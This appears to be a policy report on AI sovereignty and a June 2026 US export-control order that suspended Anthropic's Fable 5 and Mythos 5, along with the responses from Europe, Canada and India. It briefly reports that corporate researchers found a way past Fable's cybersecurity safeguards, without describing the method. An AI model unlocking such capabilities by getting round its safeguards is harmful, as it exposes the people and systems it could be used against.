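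The hospital would learn a good deal from this about its cloud provider, but little about its AI model. The criteria for the four levels mention AI only to stop foreign AI systems from training on the customer's data. They don't specify whether a model's weights count as software. If weights do count, a level 2 provider that offered a closed American model would need a plan for replacing it, and a level 4 provider could hardly use one. If they don't, the hospital could have a fully European cloud and still lose its model. The Commission had spent more than a year designing protection against losing a cloud, but had given much less thought to a model being cut off, as happened nine days later.

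### The dispute over ownership rules

Chavez makes the main argument against the bill, which is that a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and updates, so Washington could interrupt it through its suppliers. He thinks Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return.

The criticism is strongest for chips, because the criteria do not cover hardware at any of the four levels. Even a level 4 provider could fill its data centre with Nvidia processors. But those processors would keep working after an embargo, so the remaining risk would take effect slowly, while the ownership rules address one that could take effect quickly. On software, the criticism applies much more to levels 2 and 3 than to level 4, which requires that no foreign company or government control how the software develops. The bill also expects fewer services at level 4 than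 at any other level.

The Commission argues that ownership determines which government can give a provider orders. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of its cloud market, so one foreign decision could affect many public services at once. The Commission calls the approach proportionate because most public services would not need the highest levels, and it prefers one European standard to a different one in each country. Chavez himself says that rules on ownership are one of the few remedies Europe can adopt without American cooperation.

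Others thought the package too weak. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the Commission left out an explicit "Buy European" requirement to avoid American retaliation. Public buyers would have to give some credit for European technology in tenders for innovative services, but that credit could not decide who wins. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". AK EUROPA's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* reports that in the European Parliament, Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed the package's preference for European services in sensitive contracts, while Alexandra Geese complained that it lacked clear guidelines for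 choosing European products.

The package looks like a hedge. Most public bodies could keep their American suppliers, and only the sensitive minority would have to buy something else. The Commission wanted to reduce its dependence on the US but feared what Washington would do if it tried to end that dependence.

### India and Canada

India and Canada had committed money to their own AI before Trump returned to office. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The largest share was for computing power, including at least 10,000 processors that Indian companies and researchers could use at a subsidised price. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a model that would work well in Indian languages.

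Sovereign AI was a prominent subject at the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, where delegates discussed a coalition of "middle powers". India did not treat this as a break with the United States, and at the same summit, Nolan reports, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing in April 2024. That December it divided the money among public supercomputers, private data centres and subsidies to help smaller companies buy computing time. The government presented the programme mainly as help for Canadian researchers and companies that were short of computing power. Its November 2025 budget proposed C$926 million over five years for large public AI facilities, but C$800 million of this came from money it had already set aside.

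By then Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it the 51st state. If fear of the United States had been driving Canada's spending on AI computing, that spending should have risen sharply that year, but the budget item included only about C$126 million in new money. Canada may have responded in other ways, but this case suggests that a government's headline figures are an unreliable guide to its motives.

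### Why governments wanted their own AI

Data protection was the oldest motive in Europe. According to Rudolph, the term "sovereign cloud" goes back to at least 2016, when it described French efforts to keep data away from American investigators. Fear of a cutoff became prominent only in 2025. The sanctions clause at level 2 is good evidence that the Commission took this fear seriously, because a law that was only about privacy or jobs would be unlikely to include one.

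There is just as much evidence of industrial policy. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and the European Commission wants to raise it by 2035. The Commission begins its case for technological sovereignty with productivity and competitiveness, and it also promises jobs for engineers. Those reasons would still apply if the US gave up its power to cut off other countries' access.

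Chavez proposes a way to tell the motives apart. If Washington passed a law limiting cutoffs and demands for data, and American services still did not qualify for the middle levels, that would show the rules were industrial policy. This is a good test, but the bill's trade conditions complicate it. Even with no remaining worry about a cutoff, the Commission could reject the United States for closing its procurement market.

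Language and culture mattered more in India than in Europe, whose criteria for cloud services do not mention language. The best foreign models may serve speakers of India's smaller languages poorly, and an American promise of uninterrupted access would not change that.

These motives overlap, and a politician who wants a data centre for its jobs has good reason to talk about foreign threats, but the dates help to separate them. The Commission began consulting on its cloud bill in October 2024, before Trump's re-election, and opened the public consultation in April 2025, before the reports about Khan's email.

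| Date | Commitment | Layer | Position on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | India: about $1.25 billion over five years | Computing power and models | Under way |
| April 2024 | Canada: C$2 billion | Computing power | Under way |
| November 2025 | Canada: C$926 million, mostly money set aside earlier | Computing power | In the 2025 budget |
| June 2026 | EU: €422 billion investment target | Chips, data centres, cloud and models | Proposed, with financing unsettled |

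Some European public bodies had already begun replacing American technology. Nolan lists the European Parliament's switch from Google to Qwant, a French search engine, and moves away from Microsoft in the public sectors of Germany, France and the Netherlands. American companies still held most of the cloud market, so these moves had not yet changed it much.

A government that announced a data centre after 12 June could therefore have been carrying out an older plan. A sudden effort to secure a fallback model would be stronger evidence that a government was reacting to the cutoff, because Europe had prepared much less for losing access to AI models than to cloud services.

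## The order that took two American models offline, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had switched both off by Friday night. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

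### From release to return

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for foreigners; Anthropic disables both models | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos only | No customers | Approved US organisations |
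| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Selected partners |

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy first raised the problem on a call with the White House about something else, and that he told Bessent other companies' frontier models worried him too.

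The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials in three calls. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw anything, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

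Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Both models were offline by 10 pm, while Anthropic's older models kept running.

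Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks stalled the next day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model. Fable stayed restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

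On 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong users. He did not explain what had reduced those risks, so foreign governments have little basis for estimating how long the next restriction might last.

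### How the letter worked

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which needs no public comment because it applies an existing general rule. Under the regulation he cited, BIS can inform a company that particular exports need a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

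Those letters concerned physical chips for a country the regulation was written to cover. The June letter applied to every country, so a British bank needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence agency did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

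Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 export-control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps the law requires. They also asked what evidence the department had, whether rival models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

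#### Why a user in California can count as an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France, because the engineer could carry the knowledge home. The rule covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so a Canadian on a work visa counts as a foreign person but one with a green card does not.

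The rule applies only to a release of technology or source code, and a Fable user receives neither. BIS had excluded remote use of cloud software from its controls for the same reason in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Existing rules on ordinary software also weaken the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner object code inside the United States isn't a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone might copy the model by collecting its answers. It also points out that the regulations exempt software that is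 already widely disseminated, which might describe a model on public sale.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's best legal argument, which is broader. It holds that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for regulating such models, but it's less convincing as a reading of rules that BIS had interpreted differently for 17 years.

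The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A court could have settled that question, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the government got the result it wanted without first having to defend its legal theory.

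### Why Americans lost the models too

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from other countries, which would have been fairly easy. The order took effect at once, and the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address or American credit card doesn't show whether its owner is a citizen.

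Business customers were even harder to check, because their software sends requests to a model automatically, often for many employees at a time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the problem of models built into internal tools and autonomous agents. Suppose an engineering firm in Texas has 200 staff, three of them on work visas, and all of them use a programming tool that calls Fable. Anthropic sees requests from one company account. To comply, it would need to know which requests came from the three foreign employees or served them indirectly, and even the firm might not know that.

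Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its own staff. Rozenshtein noted that a nationality rule might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

The second letter got round this by approving organisations instead of individuals. A French engineer at an approved American power company could then use Mythos, because the exemption covered foreign employees, but an engineer doing the same job at a French power company could not.

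The worldwide shutdown probably did less practical damage than its scale suggests. Fable had been on sale for three days, and customers could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. Few hospitals can have built anything important on Fable in that time. But some business software adopts the newest model automatically, so a customer could have depended on Fable without choosing it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that work at some businesses stopped mid-task.

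### The government's security case and Anthropic's objection

The administration has said little on the record beyond Lutnick's announcements. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Anonymous officials and David Sacks have made a fuller case for the order.

Administration officials said Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public, then sold the public a version whose safeguards did not hold. Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A senior official told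 Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If officials were right about the danger, waiting for a public rulemaking would have been irresponsible.

Anthropic disputes most of this. It calls the flaw narrow and says the government had approved Fable's release and gave it no written details of the threat. A person close to the company told Politico there had been no begging, only the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the standard behind the order to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

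Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and it chose and ran the tests that supported its position. It also had a lot of money at stake, having just filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion. However, *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

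This weakens the case for singling out Fable, but it doesn't show that the models were safe. If several companies' models can do something dangerous, the government might reasonably restrict all of them, and Jassy had raised that broader worry with Bessent. The published evidence, much of it Anthropic's, suggests that officials overestimated what the Amazon report showed. They had about a day to judge it, though they may also have had classified evidence.

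#### Other possible motives

Chinese access was another concern. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more organisations. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, Herrera and Nolan write, citing The Washington Post. Anthropic withdrew that company's access at the government's request. The administration had threatened export controls over the matter, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable was released.

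*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspicions about China were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic said officials had not raised these suspicions in the talks about Fable.

On the night of the order, an official gave another explanation, saying the models had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

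Some people suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. His denial has some support, since the government was evidently willing to restrict other companies' models too. On 26 June, at its request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. For foreign customers, the OpenAI case may be the more awkward precedent, because a request leaves no order to challenge in court.

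### Did Washington aim the order at its allies?

The June order, as written, cut off access. The dispute is about whether Washington meant to use its power over allies, and whether Europeans were right to call the order the "kill switch" they had feared.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the order showed Washington can withdraw a frontier model without notice, and that customers' contracts usually give them no remedy. They stress that Commerce published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026) that the order showed foreign governments and businesses that depending on American AI is itself a risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's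 AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, accepts that the dependence is real but denies that the order was a weapon against Europe. The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic did not agree, officials needed a legal power they could use that evening, and Christakis finds no obvious one that covered American users. The emergency powers law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things and prioritise defence orders. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe medicines. Export controls were available, but they apply to foreigners. Christakis concludes that the nationality rule was probably a by-product of using them.

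Both sides' accounts of the phone calls support Christakis on the most important point. Officials say they begged, while people close to Anthropic say the officials issued an ultimatum, but both describe a demand to take Fable down, with no suggestion that Americans should keep it. A government trying to pressure Europe is unlikely to have started by demanding that Americans lose access too.

Reiners (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. He calls the order a knee-jerk response and points out that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than forcing one of its most valuable companies to stop selling its products. Coercion also normally involves a demand, and the order came with none for any allied government.

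The nationality rule may still have been partly deliberate, if officials had been considering export controls for weeks because of suspected Chinese access. The target would then have been China, but the order also covered allies because the department did not exempt them. Christakis criticised the order for restricting a French specialist defending a hospital but not an American cybercriminal. He also quoted a former US official who called it "absurd" that American policy let China buy advanced chips while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model.

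The second letter is stronger evidence that Washington did not treat everyone alike. For the last four days of the controls, approved American organisations could use Mythos while allied governments could not. When the restrictions ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The administration chose to give Americans the model back first, though it does not seem to have been trying to harm Europe.

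### Whether intent matters to a customer

A hospital that loses its software suffers even if nobody intended the harm. But the motive for a cutoff matters to a government deciding how much to spend on protection, because it affects how likely the next cutoff is, what it will cover and how long it will last.

If Washington uses access to coerce other countries, a country's risk of losing it depends on its relations with the United States. A cutoff could affect almost any American service, as it apparently did at the International Criminal Court, and might last until the country gives in. An ally can reduce that risk by staying on good terms or offering concessions. If the June order was a clumsy safety measure, the risk depends on what the newest models can do. A hospital summarising patient records with an older model faces little risk, while a bank using the latest model to find flaws in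 its systems faces more. Good relations may not protect either, since even the closest allies lost access in June.

A short cutoff also does less damage. The invented example used earlier to show when building pays assumed that a cutoff cost a state $40 billion, that the yearly risk of one was as high as 5%, and that domestic capacity cost $1 billion a year. If $40 billion is the cost of losing access for a whole year, and the loss grows evenly over time, an 18-day cutoff would cost about $2 billion. A 5% yearly risk of such a cutoff gives an expected loss of about $0.1 billion a year, far too little to justify a national AI industry. The calculation understates the harm of short cutoffs in cybersecurity, though, because a defender who loses a tool for 18 days during an attack may lose far more than 5% of its yearly value.

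Woodward and Rogoyski think Washington's intent matters less than its ability to cut off access. They compare AI with GPS, arguing that allies and rivals built alternatives because Washington might deny them the signal and no assurance otherwise was fully credible. Europe had other reasons for building Galileo, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest. They are more convincing when they say that customers have to judge a supplier by what it can do. Benign intentions can also change with a new president or another alarming report.

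Christakis's explanation is only partly reassuring. If Washington restricted foreigners because it lacked a better legal tool, it could do so again whenever a new model alarms officials. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for assessing these risks and proportionate remedies for the ones it finds. A clearer power to stop a model for everyone would help allies in one respect, because officials would no longer need to use a rule about foreigners to do it. Allies could also ask for an assurance of access, but according to Reiners, the European Union had not received even an informal one by October 2026.

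Americans might keep their access under a future order. They lost Fable because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users quickly enough, and Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check AI users' nationality. If those checks become reliable, a company that receives a similar order could cut off only foreigners. Its American customers would then have much less reason to press Washington to restore access.

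## How other governments and customers responded, June to December 2026

The June order alarmed politicians across Europe, but it is much less clear that it made governments spend more on their own AI. By early December, most of the money they had announced either came from plans that predated the order or had not been budgeted. Companies seem to have kept buying American AI, although the published sales figures do not separate foreign from American customers after June.

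Speeches are the weakest evidence of a response because they don't commit the speaker to anything. A law or a budget is better evidence, and a signed contract is better still. The best evidence would be a hospital that had switched to another model for its patient summaries and kept using it.

### What politicians asked for

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the cutoff a "further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, which implies that Europe wanted to keep its access. In the European Parliament, even the members friendliest to technology companies described the order as a wake-up call, Granados Hernández wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs.

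French politicians from the centre to the far right drew the same lesson. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister running for president, wanted a law favouring European technology, more government orders for European companies and priority for those companies in buying low-carbon electricity, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Yet before the end of June, France dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, as Reiners reports. France complained about its dependence on the United States and agreed to closer ties with it in the same month, which looks more like bargaining than an attempt to break away.

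In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting Fable and had lost it overnight, though the pilots are unlikely to have progressed much in three days. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that national security now depended on AI capability. According to Nolan, Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, used the order to criticise British regulators for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry. People could cite the cutoff in support of many existing complaints, so the number of politicians who mentioned it is a poor measure of how many changed their minds.

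Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wanted Europe to invite Anthropic to move its headquarters to the EU. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls this unrealistic, and it probably is. Still, the proposal shows that some of the people most upset by the cutoff wanted the American product under a different government's control.

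European researchers also disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin thought Europe had to develop and run capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Fable or Mythos, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment, backed by a credible threat of trade retaliation. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on open-weight models, because companies might stop releasing them. All of them took the risk of a cutoff seriously, but only some wanted Europe to build its own models, so the second link in the backlash argument, that fear of a cutoff leads to demand for independent capacity, is weaker than the June headlines suggested.

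### The European Union's plans and its money

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them that technology sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment, and that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

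The €500 billion is 18% more than the €422 billion in the June package. The increase might reflect greater ambition after the cutoff, but the two figures may not cover the same things, and neither is a budget. If the order had changed governments' priorities, the change should have shown first in their willingness to pay. But Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Le Monde, reports that in November the Commission was still promising a proposal on financing and most of the money was unsecured.

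The plan for gigafactories also predates the order. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced that an EU fund would finance four of them, according to Forsal's *W Unii powstaną cztery gigafabryki AI. Jest zapowiedź KE*. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven. The extra three were a response to the order only if the EU decided on them after 12 June. Companies had until 12 November 2026 to bid, and France applied to host one of the centres (Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). A dispute among member states over how much the EU's 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness was holding up the gigafactories.

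The leaders in Dublin also discussed getting companies and public offices to adopt AI faster. Von der Leyen said 37% of EU businesses used it in 2025. Faster adoption is sensible economic policy, but in the short run much of the AI they adopt will be American. Europe could therefore become more exposed to a US cutoff even as it builds its own AI capacity.

#### The industrial AI envoy

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and chair of the German industrial company Siemens, published a blueprint in which he warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up. He wanted Europe to concentrate on fields such as manufacturing and health, where it has engineering knowledge and industrial data, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*.

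Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports that the blueprint, which is only advisory, would raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. The article also gives the blueprint's count of the most advanced AI models developed so far: 59 American, 35 Chinese and two European, with British models counted as European.

Snabe recommended investing in specialised models for industry rather than trying to close that gap in models by competing at any cost with the expensive frontier models of the United States and China (Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*). A specialised model might keep a factory running through an American cutoff, but it would not replace Mythos for a bank looking for flaws in its software. If fear of losing frontier models had been the main motive, the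 blueprint would probably have addressed that loss more directly.

The timing also leaves it unclear whether the Commission was responding to the order. It appointed Snabe on 3 June, nine days before the order. His report was due in March 2027, but the Commission brought forward the preliminary recommendations because AI was advancing so quickly, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. That reason would apply even if the US never restricted access to AI.

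#### A new fund, and a purchasing rule with an exception

The European measure most likely to be a new response to the US restrictions is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission proposed on 25 November as part of a draft law on quantum technology. The fund would buy large stakes in European companies working on critical technologies, including AI. The Straits Times' *Europe plans $70.68 billion sovereign tech equity fund to boost quantum technology* links the proposal to worries about American "kill switches" and gives the fund's target size as €50 billion. But the Commission has not allocated a budget to the fund and does not expect it to operate before 2028, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*.

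The same draft would reserve some public quantum technology contracts for companies under EU control, though companies from countries in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement could also bid. While this looks like a stronger sign of fear than the fund does, the rule as proposed might do more to keep out Chinese suppliers than American ones, because the United States belongs to that agreement and China does not.

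### Canada and its partnership with Europe

Besides announcing targets, Canada joined EuroHPC, the European body that buys and shares supercomputers, on 30 October as its 39th participating state (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER in Germany, which ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's own fastest machine ranks 95th.

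At the same summit, the two sides took the first steps towards a new data cable across the Atlantic. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The cable would reduce this dependence, which has little to do with losing Fable for 18 days.

Canada had been moving in this direction before the cutoff. Since 2024 it had been associated with Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that helps fund EuroHPC. Its national AI strategy promised "new alliances among like-minded countries" and described Canadian sovereignty as under deep challenge. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the strategy was released in the same week as the order, so officials must have written it earlier. Tariffs and President Trump's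 talk of annexation are enough to explain its language.

The partnership also relies on US hardware, because JUPITER runs on Nvidia processors. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called shared computing one of the most obvious steps for countries in Canada's position, but said it did not yet reduce dependence on the United States, where companies are building far larger clusters (UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*).

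The Canadian government also announced in October that it was taking a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models and is effectively acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha. This fits the backlash argument better, because Cohere's models could replace American ones. But Ottawa had already promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power in December 2024, so the stake extended an existing relationship. The cutoff may have made the stake easier to justify.

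India's response is harder to interpret. Its main AI programme also predates the order, and its IT secretary has reported an assurance from the United States, so the main sign of how it is responding will be whether its spending now slows.

| Response | Started before 12 June? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU cloud and chips bills | Yes, proposed on 3 June | Still proposals |
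| EU gigafactories | Yes, as a plan for four | Bids submitted for seven; public funding in dispute |
| EU industrial AI blueprint | Envoy appointed before, blueprint written after | Advice, open for consultation until January 2027 |
| EU Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | No | Proposed, without a budget |
| Canada's membership of EuroHPC | Research link since 2024 | In force |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | Earlier support, new stake | Announced |
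| Canada's C$890 million AI supercomputer | Apparently, since the 2025 budget funded such facilities | Operator due to be named in early 2027 |

### Did money move to other suppliers?

On 8 September Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever raised by a European technology company.

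The June order probably did not cause most of that increase. Within days of the order, 24 Chasa's summary of a Politico article reported that Mistral was already in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, and a round that large takes longer than a few days to negotiate. On these figures, about €8.3 billion of the €9.3 billion rise in Mistral's value, or roughly 90%, came before investors had time to react to the order. The comparison is rough because the final valuation includes the new money and the earlier one may not have. If the earlier one excluded it, Mistral's price fell slightly between the two valuations. The order may still have helped Mistral close the deal, and earlier fears of an American cutoff may have contributed to the €20 billion valuation.

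Samsung Electronics of South Korea and two other investors, one of them an EU-backed fund, led the round. Samsung's investment shows that interest in Mistral extends beyond Europe, but is weak evidence about South Korean policy. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines, had led the previous round and used Mistral's models in its own business, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected a similar arrangement with Samsung. Nvidia and several American investment firms also took part, and Mistral's data centre outside Paris is to use Nvidia chips (The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026)). Customers who move to Mistral therefore avoid an order like the one in June, but a lasting embargo on chips would still affect them.

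Mistral's sales are a better measure of demand than its valuation, which rests on investors' forecasts that can be wrong. Mensch had projected annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion in 2026, and said after the funding round that Mistral would exceed that, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*. He gave no new figure, so it is unclear whether the growth came from governments worried about Washington or from factories that liked the product.

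#### Anthropic's sales after the cutoff

Revenue at Anthropic, the company most directly affected, kept growing fast. It was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra, an investor research site citing the company's filing for its stock market listing. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Lost customers could be one reason, though few companies can more than double their sales every quarter.

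Anthropic's published revenue totals are equally compatible with a complete halt in foreign growth and with no foreign reaction at all. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's sales in 2025 (Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026)). If foreign customers still provided 35% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $4 billion, and their spending then stopped growing, American sales would have had to rise by 72% to produce the third-quarter total. That is a large increase, but half the company's growth rate in the previous quarter.

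Other figures make a mass departure of big customers unlikely. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). But most of that year came before the cutoff, and average spending could have risen even if some European accounts left. The filing warns that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, but Anthropic would face that risk even if access were perfectly reliable.

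#### What European companies chose

Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the models were still offline, reported that European companies were putting performance ahead of sovereignty. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most were prioritising AI adoption and productivity, though they were increasingly concerned about sovereignty. In May the French defence company Thales had agreed to build a "sovereign cloud" in Germany with Google, and Telefónica had signed a similar agreement for Spain.

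Those contracts are good evidence of what companies wanted before the order, but not of whether the order changed their minds. Raconteur cites a survey by Veeam, which sells data backup software, in which 83% of chief executives worldwide felt pressure to introduce AI and data projects faster, while only 30% had a clear view of where their organisations' data came from. Raconteur does not give the sample size, and these results concern speed and data management, so they don't show how many companies wanted to replace an American supplier. It would have been more useful to ask the same companies in May and again in the autumn whether they had a second model ready and had tested it.

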